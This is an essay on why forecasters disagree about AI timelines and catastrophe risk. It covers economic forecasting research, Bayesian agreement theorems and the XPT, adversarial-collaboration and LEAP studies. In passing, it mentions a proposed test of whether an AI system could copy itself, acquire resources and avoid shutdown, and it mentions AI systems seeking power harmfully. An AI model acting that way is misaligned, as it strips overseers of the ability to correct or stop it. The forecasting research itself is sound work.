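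Some AI questions have a publicly known current value. Anyone can look up the record score on FrontierMath, and US statisticians publish the labour force participation rate every month. Disagreement on such questions has to start near zero, so it can only grow, as it did on both. By contrast, experts who can't agree which drugs count as AI-discovered already disagree about the present. This explanation fits the results from LEAP and the economists' survey, but we can't tell from them whether the disagreement comes from priors or models, because forecasts with different growth rates also start together and spread out.

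### Evidence from professional economic forecasters

Economists can test these explanations with decades of repeated forecasts. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree*, used Consensus Economics' monthly survey of private-sector forecasters. On average, 26 respondents forecast US GDP growth and inflation for the current and next calendar years. The survey therefore provided forecasts for each year from 1991 to 2008 at 24 horizons, from two years to one month before the year's end.

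The standard deviation of the growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points at 24 months, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month. For inflation it was 0.44, 0.32 and 0.08. Forecasters also tended to stay at the same end of the range from year to year. If they disagreed only because of temporary, random differences in information, someone in the highest third one year would have about a one-in-three chance of being there the next. The actual chance at horizons of more than a year was 66% for growth and 70% for inflation.

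To separate the causes, Patton and Timmermann built a model of how a forecaster works:

1. The economy has a persistent part, which fades gradually, and a temporary part, which disappears at once.
2. Each forecaster receives a slightly different noisy reading of the current month and works out the best forecast from it.
3. The forecaster then moves that forecast towards their own belief about the long-run average. The weight on this belief is *E*/(*κ*² + *E*), where *E* is the expected squared error of the data-based forecast and *κ*² sets how far the forecaster trusts the data.

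The weight on the prior increases with the horizon because *E* does. In the fitted inflation model, forecasters put 99% of the weight on the data when forecasting one month ahead and 95% when forecasting three months ahead.

Patton and Timmermann then chose the model's parameters to match the survey's disagreement at each horizon and the errors of its average forecast. They could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters had identical readings of the economy, but they did reject the hypothesis that their long-run beliefs were identical. Removing differences in readings barely changed the fit for GDP growth, while removing differences in priors made it much worse at all but the shortest horizons. This is because an estimated 89% of a disturbance to growth survives each month, which leaves about 6% after two years, so even large differences about the present would hardly affect a forecast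 that far out.

The result for growth is persuasive, with some limits. The estimates of how much the readings differ are very imprecise, so the failure to reject identical readings is weaker evidence than the comparison of fits. The model also assumes that forecasters see the same figures for the previous month, so private information can only concern the latest month and has little chance to affect disagreement at long horizons. The model fails for inflation, because forecasters disagreed much more in the last few months than it allows. The "prior" in the model is each forecaster's long-run average. Patton and Timmermann say they can't tell from their data whether those averages differ because people use different statistical models or because they rely on different periods of history.

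Disagreement about growth was also larger in bad times. The gap between interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds widens in downturns, and a doubling of that gap went with about a third more variance in the forecasts. Patton and Timmermann attribute this to forecasters giving their priors more weight when current data seem less reliable, rather than to wider differences in information. If the same is true of AI, a period of rapid and confusing change could increase disagreement among forecasters even if they all read the same news.

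Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, attributed disagreement in a similar multi-country panel to differences in initial beliefs, in the weights on those beliefs, and in interpretations of public information. Initial beliefs explained nearly all of the disagreement 24 months ahead, but only 30% at the shortest horizons. In a follow-up on the G7 countries, *Learning and heterogeneity in GDP and inflation forecasts*, they found that GDP forecasts carried little information beyond six quarters, while inflation forecasts were still useful after two years and, for some countries, three. Priors therefore start to dominate at different horizons for different variables, and there is no reason to expect a single horizon for all AI questions.

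Disagreement doesn't always grow with the horizon. *Fundamental Disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2013) used a US survey of about 50 financial institutions from 1986 to 2013, with forecasts for horizons from the next quarter to 6–11 years ahead. It measured disagreement as the average of the ten highest forecasts minus the average of the ten lowest. Disagreement fell with the horizon for output growth, stayed roughly flat for inflation and rose for the federal funds rate, the main interest rate of the US central bank. The 2016 journal version reports the same patterns.

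These patterns match the two panels in the table. Everyone knows today's federal funds rate, so forecasts for the next quarter are close together, and differences about the long run appear gradually as the horizon lengthens. Next quarter's output growth is hard to estimate even just before the quarter begins, so disagreement starts high.

Andrade and colleagues' result for output growth conflicts with Patton and Timmermann's partly because the surveys are designed differently. Patton and Timmermann use Consensus Economics forecasts for a fixed target year, so by the later forecasts much of the year has already happened and there is less left to disagree about. Andrade and colleagues, like LEAP, compare forecasts made on one date for several horizons. Their output result is also harder to interpret because the nearest forecasts are for a single quarter and the most distant are for a five-year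 average, which is smoother. An analyst comparing AI forecasts for different dates should check that the averaging periods match.

Andrade and colleagues also dispute the role of priors. In their model, everyone knows how the economy works and nobody starts with a special belief about the long run. But the long-run averages drift slowly, and forecasters have to infer them from imperfect data. In one version, each person sees slightly different figures. In the other, people see exact figures but update only occasionally, with 26% taking in the latest output figure each quarter. Either way, they arrive at different estimates of the long-run averages. After the researchers fitted the model to the economic data, next-quarter disagreement and the size of movements in the average forecast, it reproduced all three slopes. When they removed the drift, long-run disagreement disappeared. The model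 could not reproduce how much medium- and long-run disagreement changes over time.

Patton and Timmermann's result rules out different information about the present as the main cause of long-run disagreement about growth, but not different information about the long run itself. Andrade and colleagues argue that fixed priors would make some forecasters reliably better than others, whereas in practice few beat the average forecast for long. But the same forecasters stay optimistic year after year. Fixed priors are the simplest explanation for this, though errors about a slow drift could also persist for years, so the existing data can't show which explanation is right. Neither model allows for forecasters who protect their reputations by publishing something other than their best estimate.

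### When shared evidence produces agreement

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, shared evidence brings people's forecasts together even if their priors differ. Suppose two people update by Bayes' rule on the same endless stream of observations, and neither gives zero probability to any event to which the other gives a positive probability. Then each assigns probability 1 to their forecasts of all later observations becoming arbitrarily close.

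Suppose two people want to know whether current AI methods will lead to AGI by 2040. Each year, researchers set targets on new benchmarks. Both people are certain that AI will meet each target with probability 80% if current methods lead to AGI and 60% if they don't, independently of the other targets. AI meets 80 of 100 targets. This evidence multiplies the odds in favour of AGI by (0.8/0.6)⁸⁰ × (0.2/0.4)²⁰, which is about 9,400. Someone who started at 1% is now at 99% and someone who started at 50% is above 99.9%, so their starting points hardly matter any more.

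Agreement can take a very long time when each observation provides little evidence. Suppose a third person is unsure which of the earlier pair is right, the one who put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2% or the one who put it at 0.002%. Ten years without a catastrophe should reduce the third person's odds on the higher figure by only 2%, and a tenfold reduction would take more than a thousand years without one. A hundredfold disagreement about a rare disaster can therefore last the whole century, even among people who update correctly, unless they find stronger evidence than the absence of a disaster.

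People may also disagree in the long run because they don't know what the evidence means. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) considers two people with different priors who observe the same infinite sequence of signals about an unknown quantity. They come to agree under very mild conditions if both are certain how to interpret the signals, but they may never agree if they are uncertain. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about interpretation can leave a large permanent disagreement.

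The benchmark example needs only one change to show why. Suppose neither person is sure how often AI would meet its targets in either case. After thousands of targets they both know that the rate is 80%. What they can conclude from this depends on how likely each thought that rate would be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of an 80% rate if current methods lead to AGI ÷ chance of an 80% rate if they don't)

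Shared evidence can create disagreement between people who start with the same forecast. Suppose two people both put the chance that current methods lead to AGI at 30%, then learn that AI companies hit 80% of their targets. One thinks that rate is four times as likely if current methods lead to AGI as if they don't, and moves to 63%. The other thinks companies would hit their targets just as often either way, and stays at 30%. Data on another thousand targets would change neither forecast, because both already know the rate.

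This is compatible with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which concerns forecasts of later observations. The two people agree on those forecasts, and both expect AI to meet 80% of next year's targets. They disagree about AGI, which the targets can't settle. Their near-term agreement and long-run disagreement can therefore persist indefinitely without either person reasoning badly. Evidence would help if they agreed in advance on how much it should shift the odds.

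### The same benchmarks, different timelines

When the AI forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil compared views, Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AGI in about 2031. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. Someone who trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does can expect scores to rise as fast as he does and still expect AGI decades later.

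METR's estimate of the longest task AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Suppose the length is now three hours and two people expect this trend to continue. One thinks AGI arrives when AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The other requires tasks that take ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The first threshold would be reached in 3.4 years and the second in 7.4, so a 120-fold difference in the threshold moves the date by only four years. For their dates to be decades apart, the two would have to disagree about whether the trend will last, or whether task length is the obstacle at all. Someone who thinks the obstacle is an ability no benchmark measures has no reason to bring their date forward when AI sets a new record.

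A larger group gives a more mixed picture than Lifland and Erdil do. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, forecast AI progress during 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and they tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others. But the two groups' forecasts for the year were about equally accurate, so the results gave neither group much reason to change its mind about the long run.

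The survey also shows that benchmarks are only loosely tied to other outcomes. Respondents' median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Forecasters could predict the score accurately and still misjudge revenue, because predicting revenue from a score requires a model of how capabilities turn into sales.

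### Sorting disagreements about AI by type

Sarma and colleagues group the disputes about AGI into three questions: whether current methods are enough to reach it, how fast it would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve once it matched people. On each question, both sides can accept much of the same evidence.

| Question | Evidence both sides can accept | Faster view | Slower view |
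|---|---|---|---|
| Are current methods enough? | Benchmark scores will keep rising | Systems are learning general skills, and more computing power will extend them | High scores may not carry over to unfamiliar problems |
| How fast will AI spread? | ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but gains were slow to show up in economic statistics | Highly capable AI will solve its own deployment problems | Regulation, infrastructure and reorganisation will take decades |
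| How fast will AI improve after matching people? | AI helps with AI research | Automated research could compress years of progress into months | Hardware, data or a shortage of new ideas will limit the pace |

The disputes differ in how easily evidence could settle them. For the dispute over current methods, Sarma and colleagues propose testing whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning, or improve only on familiar kinds of task. For the speed of improvement, they would track how much AI research is done by AI. They are least hopeful about the dispute over AI's spread through the economy, because slow gains would be expected both if AI had little effect and if companies were still reorganising around a technology that will eventually transform them. This is the situation in which Acemoglu and colleagues' two observers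 never agree. The dispute is also close to the one over economic effects that accounted for most of the disagreement among economists about 2050.

The three questions come from a literature review, much of which language models drafted and researchers checked, so they don't show how common each dispute is. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how common different disputes are, using statements about AI risk by guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, between 2018 and 2026. Several language models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from different speakers and had the models find the points of conflict. They called a conflict a "root" if settling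 the others would not remove it.

On existential risk, 40% of the root conflicts were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, 11% about values and about 4% about definitions. Present facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments, so speakers talked about facts far more than they disagreed about them. On jobs, 48% of the root conflicts were about forecasts, 38% about causes and only 7.5% about present facts.

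Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, thinks the dangers of AI are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. More data about current systems would help with these questions only if both men agreed on what the data implied.

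In the terms used for economic forecasts, conflicts over present facts are differences in information, and causal conflicts are differences in models. Conflicts over forecasts could come from either models or priors, so the study can't show how much is due to priors. It also covers only what guests chose to say in interviews, without dates or probabilities. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the conflicts were sorted into types. The findings agree with the adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters, which also traced most of the dispute to differing models and forecasts rather than to values.

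Information may still matter more for AI than for GDP. Economic forecasters work mostly from public statistics, but AI companies hold the best data on how much of their research AI now does, and Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders can't see it. These data bear on the rate of growth, and when forecasters disagree about that rate, their forecasts move further apart as the horizon lengthens, as the growth calculation shows. If private information were the main cause of disagreement, people inside the companies should agree with one another and differ from those outside. In Karger and colleagues' survey, which included company staff, forecasts differed more within groups than between them. But those forecasts were about economic outcomes, and secret data on research automation would probably make more difference to a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

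## What happened when opposing forecasters exchanged arguments

Letting forecasters share their information can test whether they disagree because they have different information. Suppose two people start by giving some disaster a 1% chance. One sees evidence that multiplies the odds by ten and moves to 9%. The other sees evidence that halves the odds and moves to 0.5%. If they tell each other everything and both trust the evidence, they should both end up at 4.8%. If they differ in their models or priors instead, each can learn everything the other knows and still disagree.

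Researchers have run this test twice on the risk of an AI disaster, and most of the disagreement survived both times.

### Four months of debate

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for questions about extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the XPT, which paid people for good arguments as well as good forecasts.

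The XPT had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Everyone forecast the chance of catastrophe and of extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. There were four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
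2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They then revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, which debated the questions and revised their forecasts again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Their teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also paid for accuracy, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants give their own forecasts and also predict those of the other superforecasters and experts. Those who predict other people's forecasts most accurately get the highest scores.

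Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports the final median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Extinction here means a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity. The last three columns are calculated from the medians.

| AI-caused event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log odds |
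|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3 | 35 | 3.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 5.3 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 | 3.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 | 2.1 |

The gap between the two groups, measured in percentage points, grows with the horizon, but it shrinks on the other two scales. The figures for 2030 deserve little weight, since few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance. However, the ratio also falls between 2050 and 2100. In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about how soon a disaster could happen.

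### How far the two groups moved

Ezra Karger described the debates to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In the private first stage, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8, and the gap in log odds shrank by less than a fifth, from 2.5 to 2.1.

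The superforecasters' median fell too, which moved it away from the experts' starting point. If the two groups had been pooling different information, their medians would have converged. A fall in both looks more like a shared reaction, either to an argument that both found reassuring or to something outside the tournament. Karger thinks the experts may have been responding to news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time. The fall is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but they were not, because the forecasters had spent months together in teams.

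Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only over long horizons.

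Another possible explanation is that hardly any of the arguments relied on facts that one side knew and the other didn't. Participants who thought extinction unlikely wrote that killing everyone would be very hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. Those who were more worried answered that an AI system might need to succeed only once, and that it could use biological weapons or technology nobody has invented yet. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates and a superforecaster who replied that these were one person's opinion and not evidence, and the two made no progress. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a consideration the other had forgotten, and the other changed their forecast.

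The groups were also closer on what AI would be able to do than on the effects this would have. The experts' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament checked this more directly by asking participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was not about whether AGI would arrive by 2070. Extending the extinction deadline to 2200 narrowed the gap more, with medians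 of 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts under the same assumption.

### A smaller group with more time

The XPT may have failed to bring forecasters closer to agreement because the discussion was too thin. Matt Clancy, who drew on the tournament for *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions, and AI was only one of several subjects. One participant recalled that about a third of their group joined the discussion at all. A superforecaster wrote that the debate had largely stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, and that the time would have been better spent on a few central disputes about AI. Others were surprised that some people gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to comment, so it's unclear how typical their groups were. Karger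 said that the organisers had not required anyone to meet by video or guided people towards the source of a dispute.

The follow-up in April and May 2023 was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the fullest account. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, wrote to one another online and held video calls. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

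The question was about an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined slightly differently from the XPT's question. The definition included extinction and any collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This narrowed the gap between the medians by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds.

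Even this small movement may have had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers had also picked people for their extreme views, and people picked that way tend to give slightly less extreme answers the second time, with or without a debate.

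Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two sides still disagreed. They could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, which Rosenberg and colleagues count as moderate evidence against poor engagement. The result isn't unusual for this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, participants rarely gave up their original theory. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

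### Why the best crux would settle so little

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. Most of the candidates would have an answer by 2030. For each one, a participant gave the probability of the event, the chance of an AI catastrophe if it happened and the chance if it didn't. Write *C* for the crux event and *U* for the catastrophe. The three numbers should then agree with the person's overall forecast:

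P(*U*) = P(*C*) P(*U* | *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) P(*U* | not *C*)

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the candidate questions in two ways. The *value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should change the gap between two people's forecasts. They expressed each score as a percentage of its maximum. The maximum value of information comes from learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

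The paper gives an example of a good score, in which a concerned person whose forecast is 25% gives the crux event a 20% chance. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Knowing whether the event happened would lower this person's expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.179. Knowing the final outcome would lower it to 0, so the crux provides about 5% of the improvement that certainty would. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least this informative.

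The crux expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. When Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, the median pair's forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer should narrow that gap to 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

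An example shows why the figure is so small. The sceptics gave the event about a 1% chance and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. A hypothetical concerned forecaster starts at 25%, gives the event a 20% chance and would raise their forecast to 37% if it happened.

| | Before | METR finds the abilities | METR doesn't find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1% | 0.09% |
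| Concerned person | 25% | 37% | 22% |
| Gap in points | 24.9 | 36 | 21.9 |
| Gap in log odds | 5.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

The expected gap depends on whose probability for the event we use. People can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they would already have changed it. So the concerned person expects the gap to narrow only because the sceptic will move, by less than 0.2 points on average. The sceptic is almost sure that METR won't find these abilities and that the concerned person will come down to 22%, and so expects the gap to narrow by 2.9 points. With a probability of 10.5%, halfway between theirs, the gap narrows by 1.5 points on average, or 6%.

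If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen in percentage points, because the concerned person's forecast would rise by 12 points and the sceptic's by less than one. In log odds it would shrink by almost a third, because the sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold. Averaged over both outcomes, the gap would narrow by only about 6% measured in percentage points and 4% in log odds, because both people think the outcome that would change their minds less is the more likely one.

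The two sides' other cruxes overlapped little. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and from whether major powers went to war. The sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were weak cruxes for both. This fits the finding that forecasters who expect AGI at very different dates can expect similar benchmark scores. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence.

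The 5% figure has two weaknesses. It covers only the questions that these participants thought of. In a follow-up, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for more informative questions by asking experts to draw simplified networks of events that lead to one another. The figure also relies on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. A sceptic who expects to move from 0.1% to 1% after a frightening discovery might move to 10%.

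### Disagreement about when

The same 22 people agreed much more about the very long run. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. These medians differ by a factor of 1.3, whereas the groups' medians for risk by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Both groups also expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group.

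Part of that convergence comes from the broader definition, and we can't tell from the study how much. But other answers suggest that the dispute is largely about timing. When the organisers asked when AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups' forecasts resemble S-shaped curves centuries apart, with the largest gap at dates between them and a small gap once both have levelled off.

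Rosenberg and colleagues trace the difference in timing to the two groups' starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The concerned participants started from cases in which less intelligent species went extinct after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. The groups therefore differed in their priors and in which evidence they counted, and neither side could have supplied a fact that settled these differences.

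### What nine months of events changed

LEAP provides a comparison without organised debate. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the question's scale, level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is the technology of a century, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture.

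| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome. By the eighth wave they most often chose level 8, and the probabilities they gave to levels 8, 9 and 10 were nearly the same as the experts'. The public, who probably follow AI least of the three groups, hardly moved, and the gap between them and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

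The XPT and LEAP are only roughly comparable, so they don't establish that events persuade forecasters where arguments don't. XPT participants forecast the chance of extinction, while LEAP participants forecast the size of AI's effects, which can be large and good. A change of 0.39 on this scale is also small compared with how much individual forecasts moved. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Much of that movement probably reflects how hard it is to give the same answer twice, and it mostly cancels out. Panel members also had access to arguments, because the institute had published the first wave's results in the meantime.

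In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about major AI risks. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters had been less worried than experts in the XPT, but they were slightly more worried about harm on this smaller scale.

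The experts' median for an AI catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity, depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Expert median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the rapid-progress figure of 10% by 2100 is lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular pace of progress. The earlier figure comes from 30 AI specialists and the later one from a much larger panel that includes economists and policy researchers, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

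The median expert's forecast for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters. But the two groups seem to have disagreed about more than the speed of progress, since in the XPT's survey the experts were still six times as worried as the superforecasters when everyone assumed AGI by 2070. The economists who forecast growth also kept disagreeing when they assumed the same AI progress.

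LEAP's members agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Events could inform this dispute before long. Both experts and superforecasters put even odds on a major harm event happening by 2035, if one ever happens, and people could then see how governments respond.

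### What the lack of agreement can reveal

New information does seem to change the views of people who know little about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a talk and discussion about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if developers build advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less (correlation −0.38). Similarly, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. Neither result explains these patterns, since the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety.

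The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration had weeks to share what they knew, but they did not come much closer together, as they should have if they disagreed only because they had different information. Karger doubts that more time would have helped and said there was no evidence that people who had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject would have agreed after 1,000. This is evidence against missing public information as the main cause of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence against private information, such as what AI companies know about their own systems, which participants may not have had or been free to share.

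The actual cause of the disagreement is much harder to identify, because different models, different priors, distrust of each other's sources and reluctance to back down in front of peers would all keep people apart after a debate. Rosenberg and colleagues say they can't tell how far beliefs came from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words or from motives unrelated to evidence. The two studies also can't show how common each cause is among forecasters in general. The organisers chose the 22 because they disagreed strongly, and a panel with milder views might be easier to move. Separating the effect of debate from the effect of news would require a second group that makes the same forecasts on the same dates without debating.

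Another round of discussion will probably leave most of a long-run disagreement in place, so anyone combining the forecasts will have to choose how much weight to give each view. Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions doesn't make that choice easier, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

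Forecasters can agree on some decisions without agreeing on the risk. The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although the experts' final estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction was eight times as high. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks, superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and AI second in their post-tournament answers.

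## Rewards, reputations and question wording

Explanations of long-run disagreement that rely on differences in information, models or priors assume that people report what they believe and answer the same question. Both assumptions are less reliable at longer horizons.

### When the payment comes too late

A proper scoring rule keeps forecasters honest only if they expect someone to work out the score and act on it. Overstating a probability by *d* raises the expected Brier score by *d*². Suppose a tournament cuts the prize by $1,000 for each full point of Brier score, and the immediate attention from a bold forecast is worth $5 for every ten percentage points of exaggeration. If the tournament pays in a year and the forecaster discounts money at 5% a year, the most profitable exaggeration is about 2.6 percentage points. With the same belief and the same value of attention, it rises to about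 16 points if the tournament pays in 24 years and there is only an even chance that the organisers will still be there to do so.

Prizes also distort forecasts of human extinction. Nobody could collect a prize afterwards, so a forecaster who cares only about the money should report 0%, whatever they believe.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) identifies three motives that can make a forecast differ from what the forecaster believes. Forecasters may want a reputation for being well informed, they may be competing to be the most accurate, or they may be biased, meaning that they have a stake in what listeners do. For example, an executive may want investors to expect rapid progress, and a campaigner may want governments to worry. Both can benefit as soon as they publish.

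### A contest that pushes forecasts apart

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists who share all their information and agree on the probability of every outcome. Regular clients monitor accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. Economists who all publish the same best estimate have to share the occasional clients, but one who publishes an unlikely figure gets them all if it proves right. The published forecasts therefore spread out until their distribution matches the probability distribution of the outcome, even though the economists all hold the same beliefs.

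Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, added private information. Everyone starts with the same prior, which has variance 1/*ν*, and each person sees a private signal of the outcome whose error has variance 1/*τ*. An honest forecast puts a weight of *τ*/(*τ* + *ν*) on the signal and the rest on the prior. A prize then goes to the forecaster closest to the outcome, which changes the best strategy:

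1. An honest forecast sits at the peak of the forecaster's own probability curve, so moving slightly away from it barely reduces the chance of being right.
2. Rivals also put weight on the prior and crowd around its mean, so moving away from the mean leaves fewer people to share the prize with.
3. Everyone therefore moves outwards, which thins the crowd until nobody gains by moving further.

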